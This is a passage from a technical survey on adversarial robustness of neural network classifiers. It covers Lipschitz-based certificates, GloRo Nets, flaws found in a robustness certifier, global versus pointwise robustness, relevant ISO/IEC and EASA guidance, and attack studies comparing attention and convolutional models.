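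$$|\Delta F_j - \Delta F_i| \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta F\|_2 \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

No rival can overtake $j$ until the perturbation has used up the whole margin $M(x)$. The safe radius therefore satisfies

$$\rho_2(x) \ge \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With $L = 2$ and a margin of 1.4, for example, the label is stable against every L2 perturbation smaller than about 0.49. Because $L$ applies everywhere, the same calculation works for any input and uses only the scores the network already computes.

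The constant also turns confidence into distance. Take a classifier that, like the logistic one, has a single score $s$ whose sign determines the label. If the confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, then $|s|$ exceeds $\ln(t/(1-t))$. Two confident inputs with different labels have scores on opposite sides of zero, so their scores differ by more than twice that amount. If the score has Lipschitz constant $L$, the inputs must be more than

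$$\frac{2}{L}\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

apart. The symmetric condition therefore holds for every $\varepsilon$ up to this distance. For the asymmetric condition, the formula guarantees half as much, because the second input needs only to reach the decision boundary. In the earlier logistic example, $L$ was 1 and $t$ was 0.75, which gives the same gap of about 2.2 between the confident regions.

For several classes whose score vector has constant $L$, the corresponding gap is $\frac{\sqrt{2}}{L}\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$. A high threshold can be hard for such a network to reach. The CIFAR-10 image discussed earlier had a margin of about 0.34 under a network with constant 1, so its softmax confidence was at most 58%. A threshold of 0.99 would exclude that image even though its certified radius is 0.24.

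### Bounding the constant layer by layer

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard, so designers usually settle for an upper bound. The most a matrix $W$ can stretch any vector in L2 length is its spectral norm, $\|W\|$. A ReLU layer never increases the distance between two vectors. For a network with $k$ linear layers and ReLUs between them, multiplying the largest possible stretches gives

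$$L \le \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\| \cdots \|W_k\|.$$

The bound can be far too high because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged. Ten such pairs give a bound of about a million for a network whose true constant is 1. Dot-product attention has no finite stretch factor over an unbounded input space, so a standard transformer has no such product.

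Leino and colleagues computed this bound for ordinary image classifiers and for networks they had trained to keep it low. The bound exceeded ten million for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which makes the certificate useless in practice, and was 15.8 for one of their own networks. By searching for pairs of inputs where the scores change quickly, they found that that network's true constant was at least 11.0, so the bound was at most 44% too high.

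### Training with the bound built in

Leino and colleagues call their networks GloRo Nets, short for globally robust. A GloRo Net adds an abstention score to an ordinary classifier. If $K_i$ is a bound on the Lipschitz constant of score $F_i$, and $j$ is the class with the highest score, the extra score is

$$F_\bot(x) = \max_{i \ne j}\big(F_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)\,\varepsilon\big).$$

The abstention score $F_\bot$ is the highest score a rival could have, relative to $j$, after the worst possible perturbation. The network abstains when $F_\bot$ is higher than every class score. For example, suppose the top two class scores are 2.0 and 1.2 and every $K_i$ is 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, $F_\bot$ is 1.8 (if no other class produces a higher value), so the network returns a label. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $F_\bot$ is 2.2 and the network abstains. Every label it returns is robust at $\varepsilon$, so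 the network satisfies the abstention condition for perturbations up to $2\varepsilon$.

Training treats abstention as a class that is never correct. The standard loss then penalises the network both for a wrong label and for a correct one that it can't certify. To reduce the loss, training has to enlarge the margins at the training inputs or lower the Lipschitz bound. A second version of the loss has separate terms for accuracy and for the gap between the network's predictions with and without the abstention score.

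The table shows the results for L2 perturbations.

| Dataset and perturbation size | Ordinary network, accuracy | GloRo accuracy | GloRo under attack | GloRo certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

The ordinary networks had a certified accuracy of 0% in all four rows with the same kind of certificate. The guarantee lowered accuracy by almost nine percentage points on CIFAR-10 but by very little on the other datasets. Leino and colleagues certified the CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, while two earlier methods for training certifiable networks took 5.8 and 2,516 seconds.

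### Can a global bound match a local one?

The steepest part of a network determines its global Lipschitz constant, even if that part is far from any realistic input. A local constant avoids this problem, so it can certify more inputs for the same network. However, Leino and colleagues prove that if a classifier's local constants certify every input in a finite set at $\varepsilon$, some other classifier gives those inputs the same labels and certifies all of them at $\varepsilon$ with its global constant.

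By the midpoint argument given earlier, two inputs with different labels that are both robust at $\varepsilon$ must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. One can therefore give every point in the space the label of the nearest input in the set. The resulting boundary is more than $\varepsilon$ from every input in the set. Now let the size of the score at each point be its distance from that boundary, with the sign showing the label. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size at every input in the set, so the global certificate covers them all. (This is the two-class case, but the result also holds for more classes.)

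The theorem doesn't show that training can find such a network. The classifier in the proof copies the label of the nearest known input, so it may label new photographs poorly. A trained network might also have a small true Lipschitz constant, but a product of layer constants too large to certify anything. The GloRo results are better evidence that global bounds are useful in practice, although certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was well below ordinary accuracy.

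### When the certifier is wrong

A program that computes robustness certificates can be wrong even when the theorem behind it is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to make the GloRo certifier approve labels that were not robust. Two came from programming errors and the third from the limits of floating-point arithmetic.

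The first error affected the calculation of spectral norms. The program calculated each norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the layer's matrix and its transpose, rescaling the vector each time. To avoid dividing by zero, it added $10^{-9}$ to the vector's length before dividing, so it underestimated the norms of layers with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an ordinary MNIST network. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which had no meaningful effect on the true Lipschitz constant. The program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a perturbation size of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the test images it had certified.

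The second error was that the program certified the label at any perturbation size when all the scores were equal, although such an input lies on the decision boundary. The floating-point failure occurred with weights of about $10^{-38}$, near the smallest numbers that 32-bit arithmetic represents at full precision. The program rounded the Lipschitz bound to zero and certified every input.

Even with the errors fixed, this way of computing the spectral norm would still approach the true value from below. If a matrix stretches one direction by 2 and the perpendicular direction by 1, its spectral norm is 2. Starting from a vector halfway between those directions, the method gives 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997 as its first three estimates. Using any of them would make the Lipschitz bound slightly too low and the certified radius slightly too large. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which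 approaches the norm from above, so the bound is always valid. It starts with the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the spectral norm, and tightens the estimate by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by its own transpose. For the same matrix, its first three estimates are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001.

The certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code, and uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of test images at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, almost the same as the 95.76% from the original program. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes, and certifying each output then took about 8 milliseconds. For a CIFAR-10 network, the bounds took 19 hours and certified accuracy was 36%. The best unverified certifiers had reached 78.1% at the same perturbation size,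 using more advanced networks than the Dafny program can handle.

Even this certifier proves a property of an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, and rounding could change a label when two scores are nearly equal. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) likewise distinguishes the theoretical network from the deployed one. Proofs from two-copy verifiers have the same gap. TwoSafe runs the real network to confirm a counterexample, but it has no comparable check for a proof of robustness.

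## Which notion suits which purpose

A global proof is much harder to obtain than a proof at one input, so it is worth the effort only when pointwise results leave an important question unanswered. That depends on which inputs matter. A doctor deciding whether to trust one scan result cares about a single input, while a regulator approving an aircraft system cares about every input the system may receive.

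### Tested inputs and new inputs

The main argument for pointwise robustness is that a classifier only has to be reliable on inputs that actually occur. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) explains that designers want to know how robust a network is around every "relevant" input, but nobody has formally described which inputs are relevant. Designers therefore use a test set as a stand-in. Pointwise robustness is also more feasible to prove. According to Athavale and colleagues, single-input verifiers can handle networks with thousands of neurons, whereas the largest network in their own evaluation of global robustness had 500 ReLUs.

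However, a deployed classifier receives inputs that nobody tested, and Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen acknowledge that proofs on a test set guarantee nothing about them. They found that even the two closest MNIST test images are 0.33 apart in L-infinity, so a proof at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for one test image never covers another. Izza and Marques-Silva argue that validating robustness on a fixed test set defeats the purpose of machine learning, because developers who knew all the future inputs wouldn't need a learned classifier.

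A system can compute a pointwise certificate for each new input when it arrives. Suppose it receives $x'$, which an attacker may have changed from an original $x$ within distance $\varepsilon$. If a verifier proves that the classifier is robust at $x'$ for $\varepsilon$, then the classifier gives $x$ and $x'$ the same label, so the attack has not altered the decision. The system does not need to see $x$. If the proof fails or takes too long, the system declines to answer.

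Certifying each input at run time works even for inputs that nobody anticipated. It also turns pointwise proofs into a global guarantee, because a system that returns only certified labels satisfies the abstention condition of Leino and colleagues. Every decision needs a proof, which rules out slow verifiers in most real-time uses, but a certificate based on the margin and a Lipschitz constant takes almost no computation once the constant is known. This approach doesn't help if a developer computes certificates on a test set and then releases the classifier without them.

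### Meaningless inputs

Global robustness covers unforeseen inputs. It also depends only on the classifier, so two laboratories with different test sets should reach the same conclusion. Athavale and colleagues consider global guarantees necessary for truly certifying a network, because checks around chosen inputs can miss unsafe behaviour elsewhere.

But hardly any possible inputs look like digits. With 256 brightness levels, there are $256^{784}$, or about $10^{1888}$, possible images of MNIST size, and almost all of them are noise. A few of these irrelevant images can determine which network counts as more robust. Suppose network A is robust around every real digit but assigns different labels to two similar images of static, both with 99% confidence. Network B often changes its label near real digits, but never when its confidence in both labels is above 90%. B then satisfies the symmetric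 condition at a lower threshold than A, even though A is the better digit classifier.

A defender of global robustness can reply that a classifier may well receive static. A broken camera can produce something like it, and an attacker may be able to submit any image. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) includes a "garbage class" in its ideal labelling, for inputs that people would not assign to any class. A classifier without such an output has to label static as some digit, but if it does so with low confidence, the confidence-based conditions allow the label to change between such inputs. How much static matters depends on who controls the inputs. It matters less for a scanner inside a sealed machine, which will rarely receive static, than for a public website that may accept any image.

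### When the label should change

A further objection is that the right label sometimes changes within $\varepsilon$, as it could in the one-feature example. A classifier that keeps its old label when the right one changes shows what Tramèr and colleagues call excessive invariance, but ordinary robustness tests count the unchanged label as a success.

To measure how often small changes to an image alter the label people give it, researchers used a program to alter 100 MNIST test images, edited another 50 by hand, and showed the results to 40 people. They counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. At an L-infinity size of 0.3, 21% of the program's changes and 26% of the hand edits succeeded. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. A perturbation of 0.4 can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.4 and lower a white one from 1 to 0.6, which leaves little of the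 original contrast.

They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. On the program's 100 images for that size, the network's label matched the original test label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof behind the certificate was correct, but it guaranteed only that the network's label would match the original one, even where people now saw a different digit.

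Training for robustness seems to make this worse. An ordinary network agreed with people on 51% of the images where the program had succeeded at 0.4, while five networks designed for robustness did so on 8% to 27%. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such networks still score well on MNIST because its digits are all tidy and centred, so crude features can predict the label. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and survives large perturbations, but it is a poor guide to whether a person would see an 8.

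A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the problem, but no single value suits every image. In one photograph of a goldfinch, an L2 change of 19 can replace the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier should respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise. A better distance would be hard to construct. If a distance always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one could classify any image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example, so constructing such a distance is as hard as classification itself.

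The true label can change within $\varepsilon$ of an image, which is a problem for both pointwise and global robustness but is harder to avoid in the global case. A pointwise claim can use a smaller $\varepsilon$ for such an image, whereas a global condition uses the same $\varepsilon$ everywhere. Suppose a clear 3 and a clear 5 are 0.4 apart. A classifier that labels both correctly can meet the asymmetric condition at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ only if its confidence is at or below the threshold on both images. The symmetric condition requires this on at least one of them. A global $\varepsilon$ therefore has to be smaller than the gap between clear examples of different classes, or the classifier must have low confidence on some clear images.

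### What each restriction costs

Restricting the domain works well for excluding meaningless inputs when each input number has a physical meaning. ISO/IEC's standard on proving robustness, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), gives the example of aircraft collision avoidance, where developers can specify the valid values of each input. A single pixel has no such meaning, and limits on individual pixels don't separate photographs from static. The standard also describes domains by broader attributes, such as a face being at least 40 by 40 pixels and more than 70% visible. People can check these attributes, but it is hard to write them as constraints that a verifier can use.

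A guarantee restricted to a domain doesn't cover inputs outside it, so someone has to check that inputs stay inside. On a connected domain, the naive condition still rules out every non-constant classifier. If the domain is too narrow, the guarantee may cover nothing of interest. For example, the box in the collision-avoidance proof might contain no inputs that the network classifies with sufficient confidence.

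A confidence threshold can be used without describing which images are meaningful, but inputs below the threshold have no guarantee. Athavale and colleagues suggest that people inspect these inputs or that the system defer the decision, though both take time.

Restricting global robustness to a distribution of inputs replaces a claim about every input with a claim about most of them. Izza and Marques-Silva object that developers must infer the distribution from a negligible part of the input space, that it may drift after deployment, and that unlikely inputs can still occur. The restriction is more reasonable against natural noise than against an attacker, who looks for rare failures.

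### Comparing architectures

The most direct way to find out which of two designs tends to withstand larger perturbations is to compare their robustness curves on the same test inputs. Because both designs share these inputs, the lack of a guarantee for other inputs matters less. ISO/IEC require that the compared networks perform the same task and that the criterion cover the same domain and prove the same objective.

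Attacks and verifiers give only bounds on these curves, so rankings based on them can be misleading. Mu and Lim warn that a ranking based on attacks may differ from the true one, because the scores depend on the attack, and that the share of inputs one can certify depends heavily on the choice of model. Suppose a verifier certifies 40% of images for network A and attacks succeed on 20%, while the figures for network B are 55% and 35%. A's robust accuracy is then between 40% and 80%, and B's is between 55% and 65%. B ranks higher by certified accuracy but A ranks higher by accuracy under attack, so the true order is unknown. Attention models are especially prone to this problem because, according to ISO/IEC, self-attention layers are the hardest part of a transformer to verify.

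A complete verifier can determine the order if it has enough time. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's tool, BaVerLy, reduces that time by verifying similar images together. It analyses each image's ball separately through the early layers, then combines balls on which the network performs similar computations and tries to complete one proof for the group. If the proof fails, the tool removes an image that may not be robust, analyses it separately and continues with the others. On fully connected and convolutional networks, this was 2.3 times faster on average than verifying images one at a time.

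A comparison should report both bounds over a range of perturbation sizes, the distance used, the attack and verifier settings, and results from several training runs. Some measures that take less computation are suitable only for comparison. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft companion standard on statistical methods, advises against using estimates based on local Lipschitz constants to assess a single model in absolute terms. A global Lipschitz bound can also help compare designs, but only alongside the margins.

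### Certifying one decision

For a single decision, the relevant property is pointwise robustness at the input that the classifier received. Robust accuracy is an average over many inputs, so even if it is 90%, this input may belong to the other 10%.

Proving the asymmetric condition also guarantees that a received input above the confidence threshold isn't a permitted perturbation of one that the classifier would have labelled differently. The symmetric condition doesn't guarantee this, because the classifier might have given the original input a different label with low confidence.

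The certificate should state the perturbation size, the distance used to measure it, and whether the bound is proved or only estimated. It should also give a reason to believe that the true label stays the same under perturbations up to that size, which people who know the subject have to judge. A radiologist, for example, may know that a small bright spot changes a diagnosis. Even with such a reason, showing that the predicted label is correct requires separate evidence.

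### Approving a system before deployment

Approval has to account for all the inputs a system may receive later, so a global guarantee over a declared domain suits it best. The guarantee needs a confidence threshold or an option to abstain, either of which excludes some inputs, so its value depends on how many it still covers.

The developer should report how much of a representative sample the guarantee covers and how many of the covered labels are correct, along with the domain, distance, perturbation size and threshold. What happens to the remaining inputs also matters. If a system handles 10,000 inputs a day and refers 5% of them to human operators, the operators have 500 cases to review each day. ISO/IEC's draft notes that when robustness relies on handing control to an operator, a test can focus on whether the system detects when a handover is needed.

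Many networks are too large for current global verifiers. A developer can instead build in a Lipschitz bound or compute certificates at run time, and use test data beforehand to estimate how often the system will abstain. If neither is practical, the main alternative is to measure robust accuracy on a representative sample, which estimates how often failures would occur if future inputs resembled the sample. That may be enough for a low-risk product exposed to natural noise, but it gives little assurance against an attacker who searches for inputs on which the classifier fails.

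Approval evidence can also become outdated. The ISO/IEC draft recommends retesting when deployment changes the network's numerical precision, and requires developers to regularly collect data from actual use and repeat the robustness assessment.

### Finding faults

A single counterexample can show a fault, so the search for one doesn't have to cover every input or offer a guarantee. ISO/IEC's draft describes sampling methods as unsound, meaning that passing their tests doesn't prove robustness, but notes that they can explore the whole input space and provide counterexamples.

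Violations of the naive condition are a poor target, because every non-constant classifier has them along its decision boundary. Violations of the symmetric condition, where two confident answers conflict, are more informative. So are violations of pointwise robustness, where the label changes close to a realistic input. Developers can also learn what went wrong more easily from realistic inputs than from two images of random noise.

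Testers should also look for excessive invariance, using a different search. For a given image, the program of Tramèr and colleagues finds the closest image of another class after small rotations and shifts. In the version that limits how many pixels change, it then copies parts of the difference into the original. People saw a new digit in 55 of 100 cases, and the successful changes affected about 26 pixels on average. The program doesn't use the classifier, so testers can try the same images on any network.

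A fault report should include both inputs, the distance between them, the classifier's labels and confidences, and the labels people would give. It should also state whether the inputs lie within the intended domain. If a search finds no fault, the report should describe the search method and how long it ran.

### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO/IEC's 2023 standard covers both local and global robustness. According to the standard, local properties are easier to specify, so they are more often verified, but their guarantees do not extend to other samples. For classification, it recommends a stability criterion that must hold over a domain and "not just for a specific set of examples". Proofs of local robustness at the points of a validation set therefore don't meet the criterion for the whole domain.

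The stability criterion also differs from global robustness, because it requires one particular decision to hold for every input in the domain. Only a constant classifier could meet it over the whole input space, but according to the standard, the criterion is suitable for domains where the expected answer is similar throughout. Such a domain could be a small ball around one photograph, or all the situations in which another aircraft is far away.

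The 2025 draft also requires developers to define the intended domain, and to specify perturbations and pass thresholds before testing. It separates robustness inside the domain from robustness outside it. For a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany, background noise falls inside the domain and Austrian German falls outside. The evidence comes from datasets that represent the domain, so the draft uses sampled points to support a claim about the domain. ISO/IEC circulated the draft for comment in December 2025, and its requirements may change.

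The European Union's aviation safety agency also refers to domains in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). It asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", and lists robustness testing as part of that evidence. It suggests asking whether validation covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, but doesn't specify a perturbation size or choose between pointwise and global robustness.

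EASA describes the EU AI Act as a framework that applies across industries, and wants it to work coherently with aviation's own safety rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which includes Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The technical meaning of robustness in aviation is therefore likely to depend heavily on EASA's specifications and guidance.

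That guidance is still developing. EASA's 2024 concept paper discusses the operational domain of a whole system and the operational design domain of its AI component. In June 2026, EASA opened a further version for ten weeks of consultation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the framework offers limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for its AI component. Defining the two domains and tracing them to the neural networks inside the component remains a key challenge.

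## Attention models at single inputs: evidence from attacks

Researchers have mostly compared attention models with other networks by attacking them at individual inputs. Studies from 2019 to 2021 often found attention models harder to fool. Later work traced much of this advantage to differences between the networks other than attention. Among networks trained to resist attacks, the most robust is now convolutional on some datasets and a transformer on others.

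### Changing one word

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, attacked classifiers that judge whether a Yelp review is positive or negative. They compared BERT, a smaller BERT without pretraining, and an LSTM. The LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word and updates an internal summary, also had an attention layer, so the experiment did not compare networks with and without attention. Each attack changed one word in each of 100 reviews that all the models had classified correctly.

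The most effective attack looked for the word that most affected the output and tried replacing it with words from the whole vocabulary. It changed the LSTM's label for 79% of the reviews, BERT's for 52% and the smaller BERT's for 53%. The reviews whose labels changed have a safe radius of 1 in Hamming distance. When the attacker could use only synonyms, the figures were 27% for the LSTM, 6% for BERT and 15% for the smaller BERT. BERT also did better than the LSTM on a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The strongest attack there succeeded on 75% of inputs for BERT and 95% for the LSTM.

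Some replacements changed what the review meant, for example by inserting "never" before a compliment. Hsieh and colleagues therefore tried a version of the attack that limited how much a replacement could change the network's representation of the sentence, and it succeeded almost as often. They then asked people to judge the altered reviews. The judgements matched the original label for 69% of the examples that had fooled BERT but only 52% of those that had fooled the LSTM, which is close to guessing between two labels. Many of the successful attacks had probably changed the right label or made the sentence meaningless, and this affected the LSTM's results more than BERT's.

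Hsieh and colleagues also tried to explain the difference mathematically. An altered token can affect every output of an attention layer, which suggests that attention should be fragile. For each of the other tokens, however, only one inner product changes. Suppose the tokens are vectors of length 1, spread evenly over all directions in $d$ dimensions, and one of them moves by $\Delta$. The average change in another token's inner product with it is then at most

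$$\frac{\|W_Q\|\,\|W_K\|\,\|\Delta\|}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the bound shrinks as $d$ grows. For $d = 400$, the average change is at most a twentieth of the worst case. A recurrent network, by contrast, passes the altered summary to every later word.

This theorem has little bearing on deliberate attacks, because an attacker chooses the most damaging word and real tokens may not be evenly spread. It also covers only the attention weights in one layer, which don't determine the label by themselves.

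### Vision transformers and matched training

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared vision transformers with ResNets on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using perturbations that changed each pixel by at most one grey level, or 1/255. When the networks were trained on 1.3 million images, transformers were more robust than ResNets of similar size. With 12.8 million images, transformers did better against an attack that takes several small steps along the gradient, but ResNets did better against a single-step attack.

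The multi-step attack fooled the networks more often, so it gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suspect that a transformer's first layer makes it unusually vulnerable to the single-step attack. That layer applies one large matrix to each image patch, which may help a single gradient reveal a pattern that works across a wide area.

The two kinds of network were also vulnerable to different perturbations. Those computed for a transformer lowered a ResNet's accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, and those computed for a ResNet lowered a transformer's by at most 0.6 points.

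In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier comparisons had used networks of different sizes and trained them differently. They compared ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters) with DeiT-S, a vision transformer (about 22 million). The two networks had almost identical accuracy after ordinary training for the same number of passes through ImageNet. Bai, Mei and colleagues then tested both with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. At an L-infinity perturbation size of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, DeiT-S had a robust accuracy of 22.1% and ResNet-50 had 17.8%. At 4/255, both had 0%.

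Bai and colleagues then used adversarial training at 4/255. The table shows robust accuracy at that size under attacks of increasing strength.

| Network | Activation function | No attack | 5 steps | 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 38.7% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 44.0% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 44.0% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

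DeiT-S beat the standard ResNet-50 by nine points under AutoAttack. The lead disappeared when Bai and colleagues replaced the ResNet's ReLUs with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape that transformers use by default. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and this lack of smoothness seems to weaken adversarial training.

The two training recipes still differed in other ways. ResNet-50's training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser and became unstable with the transformer's strong data augmentation, which alters and mixes the training images. DeiT-S needed that augmentation, but its training failed until Bai and colleagues introduced the augmentation gradually. With the ResNet's recipe, DeiT-S lost 8.4 points against the 100-step attack. The experiment therefore shows that a network without attention can match this transformer when each has a recipe that suits it, but not that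 both designs respond equally well to the same training.

Training also explained a larger gap in a test where the attacker covers up to 10% of the image with textured patches. After ordinary training, DeiT-S classified 47.7% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 reached 52.4% when trained with two of DeiT-S's augmentation methods. Most of the gain came from CutMix, which pastes part of one training image onto another and so prepares a network for patches. Bai and colleagues did find an advantage for the transformer that they attribute largely to attention, but on unusual or stylised images rather than under deliberate attack.

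### Robustly trained networks in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack and lowers a network's score if someone finds a more effective attack. The table gives the leading network on each of three datasets, and the highest-ranked transformer on CIFAR-10. All perturbations are measured in the L-infinity norm. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), an analysis of 186 networks from the leaderboard. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

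| Dataset and perturbation size | Network | Type | No attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | Convolutional | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | XCiT-L12 | Transformer | 91.7% | 57.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | Convolutional | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | Transformer | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The highest-ranked transformer on CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12, is in 44th place with 57.6% accuracy under attack, 16 points behind the leader. Much of that gap could come from training. The leader used 300 million additional synthetic images, and results for one convolutional design, WideResNet-28-10, range from 0% after ordinary training to 67.7%. In 2022, the year XCiT-L12 came out, a WideResNet-70-16 trained without extra images also reached 57.6%.

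On ImageNet, the top-ranked model is a transformer that applies attention within small windows of the image, but convolutional networks are also near the top. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet entries in February 2025 included two sizes of Swin and two of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers.

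As Bunzel notes, the leaderboard's newest network is from 2024, so the 2026 rankings don't show what later designs can do. The rankings also leave open how much scale matters. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet in L-infinity, 11.4 points above the previous record, for a plain vision transformer with a billion parameters trained on about a billion images. Measuring how much attention contributed would require a convolutional network of the same size trained on the same images.

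More controlled comparisons have tended to favour convolution, or a mixture of convolution and attention. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, replaced the first layer of both a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer with a small stack of convolutions. The modified ConvNeXt was the most robust to L-infinity perturbations, the kind used in training, while the modified transformer was the most robust to kinds not used in training.

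*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks with up to 90 million parameters. The researchers adapted every network to six small datasets with adversarial training at an L-infinity size of 4/255, tuning the training settings separately for each network. They then measured accuracy on clean images, on images with common faults such as blur, and under AutoAttack in three distances: 4/255 in L-infinity, 2 in L2, and 75 in L1, which is the total size of the changes to all the input numbers.

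A convolutional network did best on all six datasets. A ConvNeXt had the highest average accuracy, 66% across all datasets and tests, followed by two networks that combine convolution and attention. Among the smallest networks, with 5 to 10 million parameters, one of these hybrids came first. The average includes clean images and several kinds of perturbation, so it isn't comparable with the robust accuracies on RobustBench.

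The choice of training loss also affected the comparison. The researchers tried ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, a loss that also penalises differences between a network's predictions on the original and perturbed images. TRADES helped convolutional and hybrid networks but made little difference to attention-based ones. Attention-based networks would therefore have compared more favourably in a study that used only ordinary adversarial training.

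None of these experiments isolates the effect of attention. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes earlier comparisons as largely empirical because they measure differences in performance without analysing the role of attention in adversarial training.

### Three traffic-sign networks

Zhang's student project at Oxford compared three much smaller networks, none adversarially trained, that sorted German traffic signs into 43 classes. The plain network had four convolutional layers. The self-attention network followed the design of Bello and colleagues and used dot-product attention to produce a quarter of the channels in two of its layers. The third network used the part of CBAM that assigns a weight to each position. Test accuracy was 93.3% for the plain network and 94.7% for each of the other two.

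Zhang reduced the images to 24 by 24 pixels, leaving 1,728 input numbers, and drew one correctly classified image at random from each class. DeepGame, a tool built by Wu and colleagues, then searched for adversarial examples by simulating a game between two cooperating players. One player chooses a group of pixels and the other raises or lowers one number in that group. They repeat this until the label changes or the image's L2 distance from the original exceeds 10. The tool finds upper bounds on the safe radius by running many partly random games, favouring moves that have led to close adversarial examples.

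The search fooled all three networks on 41 of the 43 images. The table shows how often each network had the smallest upper bound, meaning the nearest adversarial example, and how often it had the largest lower bound.

| Network | Nearest adversarial example | Largest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22% (9 images) | 39% |
| CBAM | 29% (12 images) | 23% |
| Self-attention | 49% (20 images) | 38% |

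The search found the closest adversarial example against the self-attention network more often than against either of the others, which is a sign of fragility. (Zhang calls the smallest upper bound the "best", meaning the best search result.) For most images, the search also found more adversarial examples against the self-attention network than against the others. These patterns changed little when Zhang varied the search settings. Zhang concludes that the self-attention network may be less robust, but notes that the networks' ranking depended heavily on the image.

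The distance to an adversarial example also doesn't show how serious the mistake is. For one sign with a speed limit of 20, the nearest adversarial examples caused the plain and self-attention networks to predict 30, with 64% and 73% confidence, and the CBAM network to predict 80, with 96% confidence.

The upper bounds are valid but may be far from the true safe radii. Each search step changed an input value by 1, clipped to the pixel range, so every altered value ended at 0 or 1. Changing four values from 0 to 1 gives an L2 distance of 2, whereas changing all 1,728 values by 0.02 gives a distance of 0.83. The search could not find small changes spread across many values, which might have ranked the networks differently.

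The lower bounds are much weaker evidence. They assume that steps of 0.01 were small enough, which is unproved without a Lipschitz constant. They also apply only to grid points, so one still has to subtract half the diagonal of a grid cell, $0.005 \times \sqrt{1728} \approx 0.21$. For the image whose bounds Zhang plots, the upper bound was at most 10 and the lower bound was orders of magnitude smaller, so the lower bound was probably below 0.21 and would guarantee nothing even if the steps were small enough.

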